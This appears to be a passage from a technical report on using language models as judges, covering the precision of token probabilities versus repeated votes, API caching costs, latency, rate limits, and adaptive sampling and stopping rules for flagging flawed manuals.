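$$p(1-p) = \operatorname{Var}(p_r) + \operatorname{E}\left[p_r(1-p_r)\right]$$

The first part comes from differences between traces, and the second from the final random choice between "yes" and "no". Averaging the probabilities instead of the verdicts removes only the second part. In the example, the total is 0.240, of which 0.217 comes from differences between traces. Averaging the yes-probabilities from ten traces is therefore about as precise as averaging eleven verdicts. If the judge answers without reasoning, traces don't vary, so one probability is enough.

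Measurements suggest that a judge's final choice is usually nearly settled once its reasoning is complete. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate single responses from RewardBench and measured the standard deviation of the rating distribution given by its token probabilities. On a 0-to-1 scale, this averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original nine-point scale. They generated only the most likely reasoning trace for each response, so the figure with reasoning excludes variation between traces.

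This narrowing explains why the mean lost much of its advantage in the right-hand half of the table. For GPT-4o, the mean beat the most likely rating by 4.0 points without reasoning and by 2.3 points with it. Removing the reasoning improved the mean's accuracy by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges, but by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o, the strongest judge.

Reasoning did help in some formats. When Llama-3.1-8B stated a preference between two responses, its accuracy using the probabilities was 74.2% with reasoning and 68.6% without. GPT-4o was less accurate with reasoning (88.6%) than without it (90.5%). The explanations were short and came from models that predate today's reasoning models, so these results are weak evidence that a current judge should skip its reasoning. A judge that has to recalculate a load table will probably do better if it can reason first.

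Wang and colleagues did not test averages over many reasoning traces. Dadkhahi and colleagues showed that votes from reasoning judges are worth combining, but they didn't compare them with token probabilities. Neither study compared one probability from a judge that answers immediately with several votes from the same judge after reasoning.

When a judge model always reasons before its verdict, one call can't return the overall yes-rate, and sampling several traces is the only direct way to estimate it. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, reports that such models used up a 10-token limit before giving any verdict and needed a temperature above 0 to produce valid output.

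### Access to probabilities and temperature

Using token probabilities also depends on whether the provider returns them. Wang and colleagues got them from GPT-4o. Villuri and colleagues tested only open models because, they write, commercial interfaces to frontier judges do not expose the raw scores from which the probabilities are calculated. Some models, such as Claude 5 Sonnet and gpt-5-nano, also don't let users control temperature. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, and could apply settings to reduce randomness only where the interface supported them.

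Commercial interfaces that return probabilities typically list only the 20 most likely tokens. Gulati and Wunder simulated this limit on their three open models by discarding all other tokens. The AUROC changed by less than 0.0001, and at most 7 of 4,883 answers had neither verdict in the list.

That reassuring result may not hold for a more confident judge. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, the interface returned the 100 most likely tokens, but for 84% to 99% of Gemma's scores the less likely verdict was not among them. Its probability is then known only to be below some limit, and documents that differ in log-odds can end up tied. Counting how often both "yes" and "no" appear in the list will show whether this is a problem.

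The surest way to check whether a particular model's token probabilities can replace repeated sampling is to compare the two. The publisher can request token probabilities for a borderline document, then ask the same question 100 times at temperature 1. If the reported probability of "yes" is 0.60, the share of yes answers should fall between about 0.50 and 0.70. A larger gap suggests that the judge is reasoning before it answers, that the first token isn't the verdict, or that the provider has adjusted the probabilities.

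If the provider hides token probabilities but allows temperatures above 1, raising the temperature can make the votes of a one-token judge more informative. At temperature 1, a document with a yes-rate of 0.98 gets five yeses out of five 90% of the time, and one with a yes-rate of 0.998 does so 99% of the time. At temperature 2, the yes-rates fall to 0.875 and 0.957 by the log-odds formula above, and the chances of five yeses fall to 51% and 80%. Five votes then separate the two documents more often, but they still give a much rougher score than one token probability would.

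## What do K samples cost in tokens, money and time?

Storf and colleagues averaged five verdicts per record, which took five calls to the judge. Providers charge separately for input tokens (the instructions and the document) and output tokens (whatever the judge writes), and all five calls have the same input. If the provider discounts input it has recently processed, five answers can cost less than twice as much as one.

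The saving depends on how the price of a call divides between input and output. Let β be the output cost of one answer divided by its input cost. (It is unrelated to the β in earlier formulas.) Counting the input cost as 1, one answer costs 1 + β, and *K* separate calls at full price cost exactly *K* times as much. If the provider charges for the input once and returns *K* answers, the cost relative to one answer is

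$$\frac{1+K\beta}{1+\beta}$$

This is close to 1 when the answers are very short compared with the document, and approaches *K* as they get longer.

Prompt caching is a third arrangement, in which the provider keeps its processed version of the input and charges less when a later call starts with the same text. If the first call pays *w* times the ordinary input price and each later call pays *r* times that price, the ratio is

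$$\frac{w+(K-1)\,r+K\beta}{1+\beta}$$

### A worked example

Suppose the publisher's manual is 20,000 tokens long, and the judge costs $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, as GPT-5.4 did in Lail and Markham's test. Reading the manual once costs 5 cents. A 300-token answer adds 0.45 cents, so β is 0.09, while a 3,000-token answer adds 4.5 cents, so β is 0.9. The table gives the calculated cost per manual, with the ratio to the one-answer cost in brackets.

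| Arrangement | 300 output tokens per answer | 3,000 output tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5.45 cents | 9.5 cents |
| Five separate calls at full price | 27.25 cents (5.0) | 47.5 cents (5.0) |
| Five calls, repeated input at 10% of the price | 9.25 cents (1.7) | 29.5 cents (3.1) |
| Five answers, one charge for input | 7.25 cents (1.33) | 27.5 cents (2.9) |

The third row ignores any charge for storing the input. The fivefold figure is right for separate calls at full price, but far too high for a long document with short answers and a discount on repeated input. With long answers, most of the bill is for output, and neither discount reduces the output charge.

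Output can cost more than input even when it is much shorter. Lail and Markham's cost ratio of 5.0 for eight ratings implies a β of about 1.3, meaning that the judge's answers cost about a third more than its prompts. GPT-5.4's output tokens cost six times as much as its input tokens, so the answers were only about 22% as long as the prompts.

### Several answers from one call

Lail and Markham paid for the input once by using a setting called *n*, which asks the provider for several independent answers to one prompt. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documentation, newer models reject this setting, even when *n* is 1. For models that accept it, OpenAI charges for the output of every answer.

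Google also seems to have dropped its equivalent setting in newer models. In a bug report titled *CandidateCount > 1 returns 400*, a developer reports getting two answers per call from Gemini 2.5 Flash but an error from three Gemini 3 models. This is one user's account, and it doesn't cover Gemini 4. A publisher can check whether a model accepts the setting by making a single test call.

Asking for five verdicts in one answer is a poor substitute for sampling five separate answers. The judge would generate each verdict with the earlier ones in its context, so the five would probably agree more often than verdicts from separate answers.

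### Caching at current prices

If each call returns only one answer, the cost depends on the provider's caching terms. For its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price to store a prompt for at least 30 minutes. Reading the stored prompt costs 0.1 times the ordinary price on most of these models and 0.05 times on the newest ones. At the 0.1 rate, the input for two calls costs 1.35 times as much as for one uncached call, and the input for ten calls costs 2.15 times as much.

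Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same 1.25 multiplier for storing a prompt for five minutes. Reading the stored prompt costs 0.025 times the ordinary price on Claude Fable 5.2, 0.05 times on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.1 times on Haiku 5.5.

The figures in the next table are calculated from these terms and the prices in OpenAI's *Flagship models*, for 1,000 manuals of 20,000 tokens each. They assume that every call after the first gets the discount. The dollar amounts also assume 300 output tokens per answer.

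| Judge | One answer | Five at full price | Five with caching | Ratio with caching | Ratio with 3,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $172 | $860 | $276 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $172 | $860 | $292 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $86 | $430 | $146 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $43 | $215 | $73 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $2.15 | $10.75 | $4.05 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

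The ratios are close together because output costs exactly five times as much per token as input on all six models, and only the reading discount differs. But the dollar amounts differ by a factor of 80 between the most and least expensive judges, so the choice of judge affects the bill far more than the choice between one answer and five.

Each answer after the first costs (*r* + β)/(1 + β) times as much as a single uncached call. For GPT-6.2 Astra, this ratio is 12% with 300 output tokens and 46% with 3,000. Twenty 300-token answers would cost about 3.4 times as much as one.

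Google, by contrast, charges a tenth of the ordinary input price for cached input to Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus a storage fee of $0.50 per million tokens per hour. If Google charges the ordinary input price for the first call, five short answers cost 1.7 times as much as one when the publisher keeps the manual in the cache for five minutes, and 2.3 times as much when the publisher keeps it there for an hour. All of these prices double on January 1, 2027, so the ratios stay the same.

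Document length matters as much as the caching terms. Storf and colleagues compared answer formats on two synthetic datasets, with median records of about 4,500 and about 21,800 tokens. With GPT-6.2 Astra's terms and 300 output tokens, five verdicts would cost 2.3 times as much as one for a 4,500-token record and 1.7 times as much for a 21,800-token record.

### When the discount fails to appear

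A prompt must reach a minimum length to be cached. OpenAI requires 1,024 tokens on its recent models. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* guide gives a minimum of 512 tokens for current Claude models and says the system processes shorter prompts at full price without returning an error. Five calls to a judge that reads a short chatbot answer may therefore cost five times as much as one.

Lengthening such a prompt can lower its cost. OpenAI gives a formula for the break-even point. If *M* is the minimum length, and a prompt is just over

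$$M\left(r+\frac{w-r}{K}\right)$$

tokens long, it is cheaper to extend it to *M* tokens and cache it. With five calls at GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, the threshold is about 297 tokens. A publisher with a 600-token prompt could add worked examples of serious errors until it reached 1,024 tokens, and pay less for five answers than before. The examples could also change the judge's verdicts, so the publisher would have to test the longer prompt on labelled documents.

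The discount applies only to text that is identical from the start of the prompt. If the publisher's software puts the time of day at the top, no call matches the cache and the publisher pays the 1.25 rate every time, which costs more than not caching. Anthropic describes this placement as a common mistake. Anything that changes between calls belongs at the end, after the part marked for storage.

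Heavy traffic can also reduce the savings from caching. OpenAI keeps cached prompts on individual machines, and above about 15 requests per minute it may send some requests to a machine without a copy. OpenAI and Anthropic report the number of cached tokens with each response, so the publisher can check a day's calls and replace the assumed discount with the actual one.

### Reasoning the user pays for but may not want

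A yes/no verdict needs only one output token. If the judge wrote nothing else, β would be almost zero with a 20,000-token manual, and five cached answers from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost 1.45 times as much as one. But many current models write out reasoning before the verdict, and providers charge for it. Google's output prices, for example, include "thinking tokens".

Only some models let the user turn reasoning off. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra has a "none" setting for reasoning effort, but the lowest setting on GPT-6.1 Sol is "low". A publisher using Sol therefore can't reduce β to the cost of one token. The amount of reasoning may also vary a lot between documents, so the sensible way to estimate β is to run a sample of documents and read the output token counts from the bill.

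### Waiting for five answers

If the publisher makes the calls one after another, the average wait is *K* times the mean time of one call. Five calls that average 10 seconds each take 50 seconds.

Parallel calls run at the same time, but the publisher has to wait for the slowest one. A simple model treats the times as independent and exponentially distributed, which means that however long a call has been running, its expected remaining time is the same. If the mean is μ and five calls are running, the first finishes after μ/5 on average. Four are left, and the next finishes μ/4 later, and so on. The expected total is

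$$\mu\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{K}\right)$$

For five calls this is 2.28μ, or about 23 seconds. It grows slowly, to 3.4μ for sixteen calls and 3.6μ for twenty.

The exponential model probably overestimates how long parallel judge calls take, because it allows some calls to finish almost instantly and others to take many times the average. Every real call needs some minimum time to read the document and write an answer. If 6 of the 10 seconds are fixed and only the other 4 are exponential, five parallel calls take 6 + 4 × 2.28 seconds, or about 15.

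A more general result needs only the mean and the standard deviation σ of the call times. For independent calls with the same distribution, whatever its shape, the expected wait for the slowest is at most

$$\mu+\sigma\,\frac{K-1}{\sqrt{2K-1}}$$

With *K* = 5, this upper bound is μ + 1.33σ. If the publisher's logged call times have a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 3 seconds, five parallel calls will take at most 14 seconds on average.

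The publisher could also start six calls and use the first five answers. In the exponential model, this cuts the expected wait from 2.28μ to 1.45μ, and with short cached answers the sixth call adds about 12% of the price of a single call. But a judge that recalculates a load table will take longer than one that skims it, and is more likely to find the error. Dropping the slowest answer could therefore remove more yeses than noes, which would lower the vote share for the documents the publisher wants to find.

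### Cheap calls and fast calls conflict

Calls sent in parallel may not be able to share a cached prompt. Anthropic makes a stored prompt available only once the first response has started, so if the publisher sends five calls at the same moment, none of them can use a stored copy. If Anthropic charges for storing the prompt on all five, the input costs 6.25 times the ordinary price of one call's input. With short answers, the five calls together cost about 6.2 times as much as one call without caching.

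The publisher can fix this by sending one call, waiting until its answer begins, and then sending the other four. The extra delay is the time before the first word, which is shorter than the time for the whole answer. OpenAI also offers a "prewarm" request that stores the prompt without producing output, after which the publisher can send all five calls together. If OpenAI charges its usual storing rate for the prewarm request, five short answers from GPT-6.2 Astra cost 1.74 times as much as one, compared with 1.70 times without prewarming.

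When calls run in sequence, the stored copy may expire before the next call starts. Anthropic counts its default five minutes from the start of a request, so if a judge reasons for four minutes, the next call has to start within about a minute of the answer. Each use restarts the five minutes at no charge, but a judge that regularly takes longer than that per answer would miss the cache every time. Paying twice the input price for an hour's storage avoids this, but on Claude Opus 5.5 it raises the cost of five 3,000-token answers from 3.0 to 3.4 times the cost of one.

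Caching can also cut the wait for the first output token, by up to 80% according to OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*. It doesn't shorten the time the judge then spends writing, so it will save little time for a judge that reasons at length.

Anthropic's fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second for twice the price. All the calls about one document should use the same speed, because switching between fast and standard mode makes most of the stored prompt unusable.

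### Rate limits and batches

Providers also limit how much a customer can send per minute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the limits for a slightly older model. A customer on the lowest paid tier can send 500 requests and 500,000 tokens per minute. With 20,000-token manuals, the token limit allows only about 24 calls a minute, far below the request limit. At that rate, one answer each for 1,000 manuals would take about 40 minutes, and five answers each almost three and a half hours.

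That estimate assumes cached tokens count in full towards the limit. If they do, a publisher waits five times as long for five answers as for one, even if its bill rises by only 70%. Customers on the highest tier have 80 times the token allowance and could get five answers for each of nearly 400 manuals a minute.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge half price for batches, which they process when they have spare capacity. Anthropic's batch discount combines with its caching discount, so five short cached answers from Claude Opus 5.5 could cost 0.85 times as much as one immediate answer. A single answer in a batch would cost 0.5 times as much as an immediate one, so five batched answers would still cost 1.7 times as much as one. The caching discount is less certain in a batch, because the provider decides when each call runs and the stored copy may have expired by then.

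For some models, OpenAI also offers 30% off for work it can finish within two hours and 40% off for work it can finish within eight. These discounts would suit judges like those of Storf and colleagues, which were designed to read completed records. A judge that has to approve an agent's action before it happens can't wait that long.

OpenAI sets a separate limit on how many tokens can be queued for batch processing. On the lowest paid tier, the limit for GPT-6 Astra is 1.5 million tokens, enough for 75 manuals with one call each or 15 manuals with five calls each. Two tiers up, the limit is 100 million tokens.

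### Judges on the publisher's own hardware

A publisher that runs an open model pays for computer time instead of tokens. The first two cost formulas still apply if β is the computing time to write one answer divided by the time to read the document. Server software that supports several answers per prompt can read the manual once and write all five answers from the same stored state.

The extra time depends on how busy the server is. With spare capacity, generating five answers in parallel usually takes much less than five times as long as generating one, because the processor loads the model's parameters once for each step and uses them for all five. On a full server, the extra answers delay other work. They also take up memory, since each answer needs its own record of what the judge has written so far. An operator can measure the slowdown by running a few hundred documents under normal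 traffic, once with one answer each and once with five, and comparing the documents completed per hour.

### Comparing the five methods

The cost column below gives calculated figures for the 20,000-token manual at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, relative to one answer with 300 tokens of output.

| Method | Input | Output | Relative cost | Time | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One yes/no answer | One reading | One answer | 1.0 | One call | Text output |
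| Five yes/no answers | Five readings, four at a discount with caching | Five answers | 1.7 with caching, 5.0 without | Five calls in sequence, or the slowest of five in parallel | Answers that vary between runs, and caching for the lower price |
| One rating | One reading | One answer | 1.0 | One call | Text output |
| Five ratings | As for five yes/no answers | Five answers | 1.7 with caching, 5.0 without | As for five yes/no answers | As for five yes/no answers |
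| One probability reading | One reading | One token, without reasoning | 0.93 | One short call | Token probabilities, and a judge that answers immediately |

A rating costs the same as a yes/no verdict because the final "7" or "yes" is a tiny part of the output. The probability reading saves only 7% here because the manual accounts for most of the cost. It would save 43% compared with a judge that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, but the publisher would lose whatever the reasoning adds to the judge's accuracy.

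Whether a model offers token probabilities is harder to predict than their price. OpenAI's API has a setting that returns them, but the company warns that support for individual settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. The option in the last row of the table isn't available on a model that always reasons first, such as GPT-6.1 Sol.

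## How should a fixed budget of judge calls be spent?

The simplest plan is to make the same number of calls for every document, but then a document that always gets the same answer receives as many calls as one whose answers differ. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) presents an algorithm that shifts calls to the documents whose scores vary most.

### Giving more calls to noisy documents

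If a document's ratings have variance σ² and the judge has rated it *n* times, the average rating has variance σ²/*n*. When the user knows the variances, the algorithm makes each call on the document with the highest σ²/*n*. If manual A's ratings have a variance of 2 and manual B's have a variance of 0.5, A ends up with four times as many calls.

In practice nobody knows the variances in advance, so the algorithm starts by rating every document the same number of times and estimating each variance. It then follows the same rule using deliberately high estimates, to avoid giving too few ratings to a document whose first few happened to agree.

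Saha and colleagues prove a limit on the worst error. For *N* documents and a total of *B* calls, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any document's average is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{B}\,\ln\frac{4NB}{\delta}}$$

When every document gets the same number of calls, the largest error depends on the variance of the noisiest document. With uneven sampling, it depends on the average variance, so uneven sampling helps most when a few documents are much noisier than the rest. "Error" means distance from the judge's long-run average score, so the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes that the judge repeats.

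Saha and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,000 chatbot responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Two small models rated each response 30 times on each of four qualities, and the researchers simulated further calls by drawing from those ratings. At an average of 50 calls per response, uneven sampling cut the largest error by 16% to 36%. The researchers conclude that it roughly halves the number of calls needed, but an average of 50 calls spread unevenly matched or beat 100 spread equally in only four of the eight comparisons.

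The algorithm made about 20 calls per response before it began to adapt. With only about ten, its advantage had disappeared by 50 calls. The formula in the proof would require more than 300 starting calls per response in this experiment, so its guarantee doesn't cover the settings that worked. A publisher limited to five or ten calls per document can't use the method as it stands.

### Spending calls near the threshold

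An accurate score for every document is also more than a detector needs. Suppose the publisher wants to flag documents with a yes-rate above 0.8. To put a document two standard errors away from that threshold takes about

$$\frac{4\,p(1-p)}{(p-0.8)^2}$$

calls. This comes to 11 calls for a yes-rate of 0.5, 36 for 0.9 and 300 for 0.75. Saha and colleagues' rule would instead give the document at 0.5 a third more calls than the one at 0.75, because yes/no answers vary most at 0.5. A document at 0.79 would need thousands of calls, so any rule that concentrates on the threshold also needs a cap.

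*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides such a rule. For each item, it keeps a running probability γ that the item's yes-rate is below the threshold. The product γ(1 − γ) is largest when it is least certain whether the yes-rate is below the threshold. The next call goes to the item where one more answer is expected to reduce this product most.

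In one test, two judges rated 100 HelpSteer2 responses from 1 to 5 to estimate how many a judge would rate 5 more than 75% of the time. The rule matched the final accuracy of equal sampling with 81% to 88% fewer calls. The conditions were favourable because Kher and colleagues chose a threshold with few responses near it and scored the total count, so errors on individual responses could cancel out. Another test measured how often a model refused harmful requests. There, the rule saved no calls at a threshold of 0.95 because the model refused nearly all the requests almost every time.

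### Stopping once the decision can't change

A simpler way to save calls works when the publisher flags documents at four yeses out of five. The publisher can stop after two noes, when the document can no longer reach four yeses, or after four yeses, when it is already flagged, and every decision will be the same as after five calls. If answers are independent, the calculated average is about 2.2 calls for a document with a yes-rate of 0.1, 3.8 for one with 0.6 and 4.3 for one with 0.9.

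The bill falls by a smaller percentage than the number of calls, because caching already makes the later calls cheap. For a 20,000-token manual at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, going from five short answers to an average of 2.2 saves about 19%. The calls also have to run one after another.

The larger drawback is that stopping early leaves the vote share incomplete. A document that stopped after two noes might have finished with anything from zero to three yeses, so its position in a ranking is uncertain. Stopping early also biases the vote share. At a yes-rate of 0.6, the average share of yeses among the answers collected falls to 0.53. If the publisher later decides to require five yeses out of five, many documents won't have a fifth answer.

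One compromise is to stop early only on noes. Documents with two noes drop out, and the rest get all five answers. This keeps nearly all the savings on documents with low yes-rates and preserves the order at the top of the list, where the editor will work.

### Tested stopping rules

Most tests of stopping rules use a model's answers to mathematics problems instead of a judge's verdicts. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules on the same stored answers from a small Qwen model, 16 for each question. The questions were 80 from GSM8K and 80 from MATH, a harder set. The most common answer to a question counted as the model's choice.

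| Rule | GSM8K accuracy | Average samples | MATH accuracy | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 samples | 86.2% | 4 | 62.5% | 4 |
| Always 8 samples | 88.8% | 8 | 70.0% | 8 |
| Always 16 samples | 88.8% | 16 | 73.8% | 16 |
| Stop when a window of two answers agrees | 88.8% | 2.8 | 70.0% | 3.7 |
| Stop when a window of three answers agrees | 88.8% | 4.3 | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| BARS, which may decline to answer | 93.8% of the 81% answered | 6.2 | 82.5% of the 50% answered | 7.8 |

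Stopping once three answers matched was as accurate as taking 16 samples and used about a quarter to three eighths as many calls. BARS is more accurate because it declines questions that its budget seems too small to settle. But a majority vote over the 16 stored answers was right on 10 of the 15 questions it declined on GSM8K, and on 26 of the 40 on MATH. With only 80 questions per set, its gain in accuracy could be due to chance.

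Matching answers are weaker evidence when the judge can only answer yes or no, because a judge with a yes-rate of 0.5 gives three identical verdicts a quarter of the time. These rules also fix the threshold for a yes/no judge at one half.

*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes Adaptive-Consistency, a 2023 rule that starts by treating all yes-rates as equally likely and stops when the current leader is probably the more common answer. At 95% confidence, four identical verdicts in a row are enough to stop. The rule can be adapted to thresholds other than one half. With a threshold of 0.8, a single no gives a 96% probability that the yes-rate is below the threshold, but 13 yeses in a row are needed to be 95% sure that it is above. The adapted rule saves many calls on sound documents, but it would drop a flawed document with a yes-rate of 0.9 after the first call 10% of the time.

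Some rules also use the model's confidence in each answer. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 on five reasoning benchmarks, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues ran a version of the rule without confidence scores, and it needed 11 samples on GSM8K and 15 on MATH. A publisher whose provider hides token probabilities may therefore save far fewer calls.

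Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, analyse a rule for yes/no verdicts that updates the odds after every answer and stops when they are decisive. They prove that the best fixed number of calls is four times what this rule needs in the limiting case where each answer carries very little information and the user tolerates almost no errors. However, their proof and their simulations with 18 models assume independent answers. If a judge repeats its mistakes, the rule would soon stop on the wrong verdict.

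Stopping rules seem safer when the goal is an overall score, because errors on individual items can cancel out. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested one at the UK AI Security Institute on an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each. Across nine settings, the rule removed 57% to 97% of the runs and led to equivalent overall conclusions. A publisher who needs a decision on each document can't rely on errors cancelling out.

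### What else the money could buy

A better prompt can correct errors that the judge would repeat on every call. Lail and Markham added a sentence to their prompt that helped GPT-5.4 at little cost, but a similar sentence made another judge worse at mathematics. None of the studies of call budgets compares extra calls with time spent on the prompt, though the publisher pays for that time only once and for extra calls on every document.

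Another option is to use a stronger judge, but larger models aren't always better judges. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) had models check 300 claims against fixed evidence. A 9-billion-parameter judge was right on 186 claims, while a 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on only 156. The larger model answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, and the smaller one did so on 93. The larger model may simply have had a stricter cutoff. If so, a graded score and a better threshold could recover some of the lost accuracy.

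The money could also buy more calls to a cheaper judge, which worked well in Lail and Markham's test. In *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recommend the judge with the lowest price multiplied by variance. A judge with a fifth of the price and three times the variance would be the better choice, because its product is 0.6 times the other judge's. This rule assumes that all the judges would average the same correct score in the long run. A cheap judge that misreads load tables breaks that assumption, and the publisher can't detect this from variance alone.

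Sometimes an ordinary program is a better use of the budget than an LLM judge. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) tested a method that adds judges one at a time until accuracy stops improving. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the method selected a program that runs unit tests, and adding any LLM judge after that brought no benefit. Adding copies of a judge already on the panel also brought no benefit. For the publisher, a script that recalculates load tables might likewise catch some errors more reliably than five judgments from a model.

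### Repeating only the borderline cases

A two-stage scheme collects one rating per document, then more only when the first is close to the threshold. Suppose one manual in ten is borderline and gets four more ratings. At GPT-6.2 Astra's prices, with caching only in the second stage, this costs about 1.16 times as much as rating every manual once. Rating every manual five times would cost 1.7 times as much as rating each once.

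This scheme selects documents by their distance from the threshold and takes every score from the same judge, unlike Lail and Markham's failed attempt to send uncertain cases to a larger model. It still can't correct the score of a flawed document that gets a 2 on its first rating.

Other two-stage schemes have saved money in tests. Villuri and colleagues suggest letting the judge write an answer only when its first token isn't a verdict, which avoided at least 58.9% of the written answers in each of their ten tests. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined a cheap decision model with LLM judges, and on two datasets the combinations were more accurate than the best LLM judge alone.

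In the same study, when the cheap model was confidently wrong, the LLM judges repeated its error about 80% to 88% of the time, so sending them those cases would have corrected few of the errors. Neither study tested the scheme described here, in which one judge rates each item once and then re-rates only the borderline ones.

### Paying for human labels

Human labels are expensive, but they can reveal errors that a judge makes every time. If an editor costs $60 an hour and takes half an hour per manual, one label costs $30. That would buy four extra cached answers from GPT-6.2 Astra for each of 250 manuals. (The editor's pay and speed are illustrative.)

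None of the studies of call budgets measures whether extra labels or extra calls improve detection more. Dadkhahi and colleagues fitted a better rule for interpreting votes with a few dozen labelled pairs, so the first labels probably help far more than later ones. Without any labels, the publisher can't set a sensible threshold or tell whether extra calls are helping.

### A pilot to run before choosing

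A publisher can compare these options on about 300 labelled documents, half of them flawed. If flawed documents are rare, a random sample would contain too few, so the publisher needs to collect known cases or insert realistic errors. Partial AUROC depends on the scores within each group and not on the groups' sizes, so the even split doesn't distort it, but inserted errors that are easier to spot than real ones would.

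For each document, the judge should answer the yes/no question ten times and give ten ratings on a scale of 1 to 10, with the same temperature and reasoning instructions throughout. If the prompt puts the document first and the question last, both formats can share the cached text. For 20,000-token manuals with 300-token answers, the 6,000 calls would then cost about $180 with GPT-6.2 Astra, far less than the editor's 150 hours of labelling.

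For each *K* from 1 to 10, the publisher draws *K* of the stored answers for every document, averages them and calculates the partial AUROC. It repeats this a few hundred times and takes the mean partial AUROC. Plotting that mean against the actual cost per document gives one curve for verdicts and one for ratings. A stronger judge, a revised prompt or a token probability can each be added to the same plot as a single point.

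The stored answers can also be used to test how early stopping and two-stage schemes would have performed, without more judge calls. To avoid overestimating how well a rule performs, the publisher should tune the rule's threshold on half of the documents and measure its performance on the other half.

Error bars should come from resampling documents, because ten answers about one manual aren't independent evidence. With 150 flawed documents, a true positive rate near 80% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, before counting the uncertainty from the sound documents. A gap as wide as the one Storf and colleagues found between ratings and verdicts would be obvious, but a 2-point gain from a fifth answer might not be.

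The pilot is also too small to confirm a very low false positive rate. Even with no false alarms among 150 sound documents, the true rate could be as high as 2%. A publisher looking for one flawed manual in a thousand would need to test the chosen method on several thousand sound documents, though an editor would need to check only the ones it flags.
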